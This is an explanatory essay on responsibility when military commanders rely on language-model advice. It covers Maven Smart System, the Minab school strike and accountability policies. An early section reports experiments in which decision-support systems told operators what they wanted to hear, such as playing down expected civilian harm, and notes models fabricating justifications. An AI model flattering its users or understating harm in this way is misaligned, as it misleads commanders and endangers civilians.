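# Who is responsible when a military commander acts on a language model's advice

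## What commanders ask language models for, and what being responsible means

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to written requests. Military staffs, especially in the United States, now use these models to summarise intelligence, propose courses of action and draft estimates, which are a staff's written assessments of a situation or of the commander's options. The commander reads the result and decides. A model used this way is a decision-support system, meaning software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but does not itself carry out the decision. A machine-drafted estimate is one written wholly or partly by a language model.

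A commander who acts on a language model's advice still makes the final decision, whereas the older debate about autonomous weapons centres on the worry that no person does. But the commander may have read a single page that the model wrote, drawn from sources that no one on the staff has read in full. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a human formally authorises the force after the system has already shaped how the choice looks. Who is responsible for a bad decision then depends on how the page was produced and on what "responsible" means, since law and military custom attach several kinds of responsibility to the same event.

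### How a language model produces an answer

The software first cuts the request, together with any documents the user has attached, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From that sequence the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer sequence until it reaches a token that marks the end of the answer. For a request $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of getting exactly that answer is

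$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Some systems also search for relevant documents, or have the model work through the problem in writing before it answers. Both can reduce errors, but the same procedure still produces the final text. Four features of that procedure matter to anyone who has to assign responsibility afterwards.

The answer depends on the wording of the request, because $x$ enters every term of the product. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, the US Army researchers Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin suggest using detailed requests, or standing instructions built into the system, to keep responses within an expected range. Whoever wrote those instructions, whether the officer at the keyboard, the unit or the vendor, therefore helps shape the output. Wording can also bias an answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways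 list telling operators what they want to hear among the failures seen in experiments. Their example is a system that plays down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

The answer can also differ from run to run. The program usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. One early difference changes the rest of the text. Hawkins and his co-authors see this as a problem for testing, and it is just as much a problem for an investigator, who cannot recover the page an officer read by typing the same request again.

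The model's text can contain invented facts and leave out real ones. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) lists hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis in any source, among the main risks of military use. Omissions are harder to catch, because a sceptical reader can ask for the source of an invented fact, but nothing in the text shows that a real one is missing. Any summary has to leave out most of its source material, so whether an omission is a fault depends on what was left out.

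A language model's prose sounds equally confident whether its answer is right or wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned commanders in 2025 that language models can present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Hawkins and his co-authors report that at an Army workshop on machine-generated courses of action, one officer worried about recommending a plan to his commander without being able to say why it was recommended. Asking the model for its reasons is a weak remedy, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the original answer, and the three researchers did not think anyone yet knew whether such explanations were reliable.

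Models have improved a great deal since these accounts appeared, but the four features come from the method and remain when errors become rarer. Rare errors may even be harder to manage, because the people reading the output get less practice at finding them.

### What staffs use the models for

Much of the documented use is ordinary desk work. CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025) summarises an April 2025 MIT Technology Review article about chatbot-style tools used for intelligence analysis during US deployments. By September 2026, one US official had told the team that nobody could bring a product into the office without running it through AI at least once, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, and partly wanted to force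 people to learn. Still, under such a rule a staff officer who sends up a machine-drafted estimate is following instructions, which matters when somebody later asks whether using the model was careless.

Planning is the more ambitious use. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action for a staff to compare, and warns against relying too heavily on its output. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists the functions of a decision-support system, including automatic drafting of situation updates, mission reports and fragmentary orders, which are short orders that amend a plan already under way. It also proposes automatic drafting of the air tasking order, which assigns a day's flights, but as an opportunity rather than current practice. Developers now market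 systems designed to act on battlefield data as well as analyse it (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*), so "advice" is a less accurate word for what these systems are meant to do.

### Maven Smart System and the models connected to it

The best-documented military setting for language models is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military and which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The platform combines satellite images, drone video, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around a possible target. In the same interface,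 the user selects the target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the effects.

Language models came later, through a separate Palantir layer called AIP. One of its tools, Maven Threads, lets users analyse documents they upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the agency that handles US satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. An unnamed official of the same agency told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS reports no measurement behind this estimate.

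Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon officials cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The officials also credited the platform with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

It is less clear which language model was used. Anthropic's Claude was the first in the system, following a partnership with Palantir in November 2024, but the Pentagon moved to remove it in 2026 after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. On 17 March, during the campaign, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that US operations in Iran were using Anthropic's products and that it would take more than a month to begin the switch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI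 Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, however, he emphasised Grok in a sworn declaration. The Justice Department filed the declaration in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre of xAI, which makes the Grok models, as Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reported. Stanley stated that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he credited the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model", a government version of Grok.

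The Debrief wrote that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles, but nothing in the passage it quotes from the declaration supports that. Stanley described Grok as assisting with missions that include targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not present the model as making battlefield decisions on its own. The quoted passage gives no dates for the 96 hours. They were busier than average, because an even pace across the 38 days would give roughly 1,370 targets in four days. Stanley may have meant the opening days, since CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but those days came before his own March statement that the move away from Claude had not started. Both models may have been running, or the declaration may overstate Grok's role, as the government was arguing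 in court that xAI's power supply mattered to national security.

By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok, Vincent reports. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), carrying a BBC story, confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational effect, according to Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026). The change still matters to someone judging a particular strike, because public statements do not establish which model produced a given page in March 2026, and a test of today's model is poor evidence about an earlier one.

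### Systems in the same debate that are not language models

Two of the best-known examples of military AI, the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender, are not language models. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel as generating lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender concerns people. Both use machine learning to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, according to a related Human Rights Watch text, *Gaza*. In IDF (2024), the Israeli military describes them as aids to intelligence processing and attributes the claim that they select targets autonomously to media reports with unidentified sources.

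The Patriot and Aegis air defences contain expert systems, which are rules written by people, and can engage incoming missiles automatically once an operator activates that mode. Maven's yellow boxes come from computer vision. An investigator can find a wrong rule in the code or look again at the image behind a wrong box. To find what is misleading in a language model's summary, somebody has to compare a page of prose with everything that went into it.

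### The rules on attacks, and an invented case

Three rules of the law of war govern the decision to attack. Their main written source is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the three rules in substance.

Distinction requires forces to aim only at military targets. A building counts as one if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Medical facilities have special protection, which they can lose if somebody uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after a warning. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attack is judged on what could be expected when the decision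 was made, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. The duty to take precautions applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it covers staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected.

The following case is invented so that its facts stay fixed, unlike those of the real strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An intelligence captain asks a language model to condense 40 reports on a compound into one page. One report, six years old, records that a wing of the compound has become a clinic, but the page omits this. The captain makes two edits and forwards the page to a colonel. After four minutes, the colonel approves a strike that kills civilians.

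The line about the clinic could be missing for several ordinary reasons. If the captain asked for a summary of military activity, a clinic fell outside the request. If the request favoured recent reporting, a six-year-old item was an obvious one to drop, although it might have been the newest evidence anyone had about that wing. The model also chooses tokens partly at random, so it could have left the clinic out by chance. If an investigator repeated the request and got a page that mentioned the clinic, this would not show that the captain had deleted it. The colonel saw a fluent page with no visible gap, and the compound may have looked like a lawful target with few civilians nearby. Responsibility then depends mainly on the duty of precautions, and specifically on whether it was feasible to check further and whose job that was.

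The facts do not specify the exact wording of the request, the content of the two edits, whether the captain had opened any of the 40 reports, whether the clinic was still running, or whether the colonel knew that a model had drafted the page. A small change in any of these can shift the blame from one person to another.

### Kinds of responsibility

People often disagree about such a case because they use "responsible" to mean different things. The word has at least seven relevant senses, each with its own threshold.

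| Kind | The question | Who can bear it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What contributed to the deaths? | People, organisations, machines, documents | A real contribution to the outcome; no fault necessary |
| Role | Whose post carries the duty to answer? | The holder of the post | Holding it at the time |
| Disciplinary | Did a service member fall short of a duty or order? | Members of the armed forces | A breach; carelessness can be enough |
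| Criminal | Did somebody commit an offence? | Chiefly individuals | A prohibited act or omission, usually with *mens rea*, the state of mind that the crime requires |
| Civil | Who must compensate the victims? | Individuals, companies, governments that allow the claim | A legal ground for the claim, damage and no immunity |
| State | Did the country break international law? | The state | A breach by its forces or other organs |
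| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Persons, and on some views groups | Enough knowledge and control, or ignorance that is itself blameworthy |

The model belongs in the first row, causal responsibility, and so does the clerk who filed the clinic report where nobody would look for it. This is the broadest kind of responsibility and the least informative, because it doesn't identify who should have acted differently. "The AI did it" can be true in this sense without answering any of the other six questions.

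Officers usually mean role responsibility when they say that the commander is responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. In this sense, the colonel answers for the strike, and may lose the command over it, even if the captain's mistake was impossible to detect. Many soldiers call this "command responsibility", but lawyers use that term more narrowly, to mean a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. If the captain was careless but committed no crime, the legal doctrine does not apply. A general who announces that the commander "takes full responsibility" is therefore not admitting guilt.

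The other kinds of responsibility can also exist without one another. A disciplinary board might reprimand the captain for forwarding a page without opening its sources, even if the facts were nowhere near enough to support a war crimes charge. The state can breach its obligations even if no court could convict anyone, because international law attributes the actions of its armed forces to it. Courts may refuse to hear the families' claims, since governments commonly keep immunity for combat, but the families may still receive a payment without any admission of fault.

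Moral blame does not automatically follow from any of these verdicts. It depends on what each person knew, could have found out and was able to change, and a model that omits a line without leaving a trace reduces all three for everyone who later relies on its output. If the deaths call for someone to answer for them and no one meets the conditions for responsibility, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The compound case may involve a moral or criminal gap, but it has no gap in role responsibility, because the colonel held the post.

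## The Minab school strike: one event, many candidates for blame

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US target data apparently still listed the building as military. The people who might be responsible range from an analyst in 2019 to the president, compared with two officers in the invented compound strike. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

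### The strike and the death toll

The bombing of Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, a working day there, while the pupils were in class. At about 11 the staff decided to close the school and started phoning parents. Some parents were still on their way when missiles began landing at about 11.22. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, later counted nine strikes on the area in 90 seconds, the fourth of which hit the school. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, carried by TribLive, also found precision hits on at least six Guard buildings. That pattern makes a stray missile unlikely, and a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact.

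The missiles were Tomahawks, and Just Security pointed out that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes with a red diamond where Minab lies, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Three days later President Trump told reporters that Iran had carried out the strike, according to The Intercept (2026).

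Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Witnesses say the principal had moved surviving pupils into a prayer room, which a second missile then struck. Just Security describes a probable third strike nearby, while later investigations confirmed two. More strikes reportedly followed at about 2.30 p.m., after Iranian media had begun to report that a girls' school had been destroyed, and Forensic Architecture argues that US forces had time to reassess before these later strikes. If the reported timing is correct, there is a separate question of whether whoever ordered the afternoon strikes met the duty of precautions.

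Published counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, with at least 95 wounded. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) in March gives at least 165. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. The counts probably differ partly because of confusion over the number 168, which some outlets use for all the dead and others for the children alone. The figure of about 120 children recurs in the later accounts and seems the most reliable.

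### How a school stayed on the list

Livingstone, citing Amnesty International's study of satellite images, reports that the school building lay inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A football pitch was visible by August 2017, and by 2018 the yard walls were pink and blue. The school also had a website and years of posts online, according to the title of the Reuters investigation.

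On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM). Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) summarises press reports about the site. According to those reports, an American analyst noted in 2019 that it seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database staffs use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The senators added "if accurate" because they had not seen the investigation.

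The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes MIDB, the database behind this failure. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so Minab was hardly an isolated case.

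Two people told the Washington Post that intelligence had labelled the building a factory or an arms depot. If they are right, someone once made a specific judgment about what the building contained, and the error was more than a failure to redraw the base's boundary.

### The people and offices in the chain

The 2019 analyst seems the least blameworthy of them, having noticed and recorded the change. Whether the analyst should also have told the people who ran the target database depends on what the procedures required, which is the first of seven questions that Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, put to Hegseth in a letter of 24 July. The later reviewers are more open to blame because they kept revalidating the site. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old. That dates it to about 2019, after the wall, the pitch and the painted yards had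 appeared, so its age alone does not explain why the reviewers missed the school.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and MARS, but blame for a stale entry may not rest with it alone, because the duty to refresh old entries seems to be spread more widely. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify old DIA data with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. It also notes that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA. A duty assigned to "intelligence officers" in general is hard to enforce against any one of them. Asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts' work. The people who ran and funded the delayed replacement are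 also in the chain of responsibility, but they are far enough removed that personal fault is difficult to establish.

Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the military usually checks a "deliberate" target, a fixed site that planners choose in advance. CENTCOM keeps a list of targets built up over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's military experts did not know whether anyone asked for that at Minab. They thought that reviewers who had only the outdated information, without older and newer images side by side, would have had little reason for doubt.

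An optional step called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone began it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. The Intercept reports that Wes Bryant, the Pentagon's senior adviser on precision warfare and civilian harm until 2025, called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine and standards. An official quoted in the same report used the phrase "colossal negligence". Shanahan and Bryant are giving informed opinions about how the system ought to work, and neither claims to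 have seen the Minab file.

The most damaging allegation is that senior officers bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen's sources told CNN this, and two of them said the officers did it for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform on which staffs develop targets. Many outlets repeated the allegation, but they all relied on CNN, so it remains one account with three anonymous sources. If it is true, these officers were in a much worse position than the invented colonel, who had no such warning. How much they are to blame depends largely on whether the warning was attached to this building or covered the whole list, and on who read it.

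No published account names the officer who approved the strike on the school. Cooper is still responsible in the role sense, because CENTCOM ran the campaign. In a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, he described AI tools as a way to sift data faster and said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, which makes it hard for him to blame the software.

Above him are Hegseth and Trump. In September, officials told Bloomberg News that Trump had demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which shortened the time for compiling targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Representative Thomas Massie cited the changes to that work under Hegseth in an article of impeachment on 9 November, and said that there is "no fog of war on the first day". The senators similarly write that the administration had spent weeks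 planning. If the staff had only days, the leaders who set the date share the blame for unchecked targets, but if it had weeks, the officers who did not check the targets had time to do so and have less of an excuse.

### Did an AI choose the school?

People suspected AI almost at once, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute over Claude. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists the strike under a heading that describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated". The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. More than 120 Democratic members of the House wrote to Hegseth in March asking about the use of AI in the strikes, and 46 senators raised the subject in a separate letter.

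Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Semafor's Albergotti that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, rather than with an AI. They said these people had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to enter that information. The New York Times (2026) had already reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error. The story of the 2019 remark, which emerged later, supplies a specific mechanism for human error, while the claim that an AI picked the school still lacks one.

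Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system told to search. But the military already had image-comparison software in February, and he reports that nobody could say whether reviewers had used it. Such software is also not reliable enough to settle the matter by itself. Air Force Times reports that Maven's overall accuracy at identifying objects is roughly 60 per cent.

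Critics object to the choice between blaming "AI" and blaming "humans". Opinio Juris argues that asking whether a system misidentified the school treats software as a separate source of error, when it is part of a larger arrangement of people, data and machines. On this view, stale data can explain why the entry was wrong, and speed can explain why nobody corrected it. Shanahan warned of "short-circuiting critical human review" and told Semafor that training would have to cover the right balance between people and machines. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two days later, Bloomberg reported that officials were calling Minab a "cascade of preventable failures" and counted overreliance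 on AI among the causes. This is some evidence against Semafor's version, because it also comes from officials and appeared six months later. But the officials' reported remarks do not specify whether "overreliance" refers to computer vision, Maven's rankings or a language model's summaries.

The accounts conflict less if we separate listing a target from choosing to strike it on a particular day. People apparently put the building on a list years ago. In February a person or a program selected it from a long list for the first hours of the war. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Nobody has published Maven's ranking of this site, but if it was high, software helped cause the deaths even though it had no part in the original mistake.

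The public evidence supports only a few statements about a language model's role. Claude, possibly alongside Grok, was running in Maven at the time, and Semafor reported that it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim about 1,000 suggestions, unless those were sites already on the list. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were at fault. No one has produced a text that a model wrote about the Minab site, or shown that anybody who approved the strike read one, but no one has ruled this out.

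Even a faultless model might not have helped. The 2019 remark was in a tool that the target database could not access, so a perfect summary of the database entry would still have described a military building. In the invented case, the summary left out a fact that was in the 40 reports, whereas at Minab the fact was missing from the entry years before anyone could have asked for a summary. A model might have made things worse by restating an old entry in fresh, confident prose, but that is conjecture.

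### The inquiry and its delays

The military knew early that the missile was probably its own. After a strike, analysts assess the damage in up to three stages. Cohen reports that the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility. On 11 March the New York Times published the preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that the cause was probably an error on the target list. NPR reported that a formal investigation had opened, which would take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not named the general in charge, who comes from outside CENTCOM. Officials told Reuters that the investigation was an administrative inquiry under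 Army Regulation 15-6, which can serve as a basis for disciplinary action.

The general submitted a first version to CENTCOM in April, where it stayed. As of early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years. It makes some sense to keep the DIA out of an inquiry into its own data, but the same reasoning counts against leaving the finished report with CENTCOM, whose commanders are among those being judged. The sources suspected a different motive. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes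 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

AP (2026) noted at the start of July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The 25 senators asked for the complete report, an unclassified public version, a plan to prevent a repetition and a briefing, all by 20 July. Kaine asked separately who still had to sign off on the report, among other questions, and set a deadline of 14 August. Asked that month whether he would release the report, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". He acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause.

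The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it struck the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict a person, and the mission's finding is about a state rather than an individual.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a mid-October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and CBS News' *Trump asking advisers if Hegseth should stay after midterm losses, sources say* (2026) reported doubts about Hegseth's future. When Massie introduced his articles of impeachment on 9 November, the Pentagon still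 described the investigation as ongoing and had not formally accepted responsibility. No news report up to then mentions anyone being disciplined for the strike. In January, the new majorities will take over the committees that can subpoena the report.

CENTCOM has already tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), an article in The Yeshiva World, a small outlet.

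### Questions that only the record can answer

Someone outside the Pentagon who wanted to assign responsibility would need at least the following:

- What did the database entry for the building say on 28 February, who last validated it, and which images did that person open?
- Did any rule in 2019 require the analyst to send the remark to the keepers of the target database?
- Did anyone begin the optional vetting, and if not, who decided against it?
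- Was the out-of-date warning attached to this building, and who saw it before the strike?
- Did one senior officer waive the warnings for the whole list, or did somebody dismiss this one individually?
- How did the site come to be among the first day's targets, and did Maven rank it?
- Did a language model produce any text about the site? If so, which model and version, from what sources, and who read it?
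- What did the people who ordered the afternoon strikes know about the morning's?

The report may answer most of these questions. Answers to those about software are less certain, because they depend on whether the systems kept the necessary records. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

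## Deciding in advance who answers for what

Many of the open questions about Minab depend on whether anyone had the job of checking that database entry. A military force can assign that job before a war starts. Since 2020 governments have published several texts on human responsibility for military AI. A reader can judge each one by how fully it specifies which person has a duty, for which act, by what standard, and with what means of checking. In the compound case, an investigator would need to know all four to decide whether the captain did wrong by forwarding a page that left out the clinic.

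### The American rules and the changes of 2026

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The principle on responsibility requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, while remaining responsible" for the AI they develop, deploy and use. It covers advice as well as weapons, and it binds the department's personnel, but only as policy, which a later secretary can change.

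Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is also binding internal policy. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive comes closer to naming persons and acts than the 2020 principles do, but its threshold for human judgment may still be low. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) points out that broad human input into where and how to use a weapon may be enough to meet it.

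The directive probably does not cover the captain's summary. Breaking Defense quotes its scope as "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", and a program that condenses 40 reports neither selects a target nor guides a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software chain leading to a strike should itself be treated as a weapon system, but adds that this would require a new definition, which suggests that the current definition excludes such software.

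In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy that weakens the standing of both the 2020 principles and the directive without mentioning either. The memorandum, from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, redefines "responsible AI" as models without ideological tuning and without vendors' limits on lawful military use. That passage does not cover who answers for an error. The strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. It also creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which as worded could include parts of the principles or the directive. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

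The strategy does call for "single accountable leaders", but they answer for the pace of seven projects. One of these develops AI agents for decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so its scope includes advice. The department also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A captain might then rely on a model released only weeks earlier, before anyone in the unit has had time to learn what it tends to leave out.

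President Trump added a second layer on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which binds all the national security agencies and covers AI of every kind. It states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met", but the obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use with the military chain of command. That is a fair summary of the memorandum as a whole, which includes much about the chain of command, but no sentence in it makes anybody answerable for checking a target. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic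 Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability" but does not specify who is accountable for what.

The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor, which had required safeguards such as testing but let agencies waive them. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter that month how he would limit the risks if a hurried revision restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. The 2020 principles also seem to remain formally in place, since nobody has publicly withdrawn them. In October the Government Accountability Office was still measuring Pentagon projects against the department's own AI guidelines, and it found that the projects did not always follow them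 closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Allied and international texts

NATO governments agreed in 2021, and confirmed in a 2024 revision, that "clear human responsibility shall apply" to AI in defence. Britain's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive to its defence ministry and forces, requires "appropriate human oversight", according to a summary by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website. Britain has gone further than most in deciding who is responsible, because each part of the ministry now has an officer for responsible AI. But these officers each supervise a whole organisation's use of AI and would not read the captain's 40 reports.

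Australia has the most specific policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability. The officer accepts the system's risks and limits in writing, chooses how humans will control it and makes sure users are trained. Transferring the capability to another Accountable Officer, for instance as it enters service, requires a written record. Delegating a task also requires one, and does not reduce the officer's accountability.

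A footnote gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers, but these people own a system and do not approve strikes with it. Everyone else is covered by a general sentence: "All Defence officials are accountable for their own contribution." In the compound case, the Accountable Officer would probably be a manager far from the headquarters. The captain and the colonel would each answer for a contribution that the policy does not define.

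The international texts are looser still, and none is legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States initiated. It calls for using AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and for training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a Call to Action in 2023 and a Blueprint for Action in 2024. According to the Blueprint, "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". The United States and China did not sign the document from the third summit, in February 2026. A state can still make such commitments binding on its own forces. Australia's policy, which binds its soldiers, states that it implements the Declaration and the first two REAIM documents.

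In 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Resolution 80/58 then convened informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which could not create duties for anyone. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), objected that the diplomatic language of "responsibility" is so abstract that it may obscure states' existing obligations. The objection has force, because the 1977 duty of precautions requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and none of the new texts specifies as exactly who must do what, and to what standard.

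| Text | Whom it binds | Does it cover advice? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
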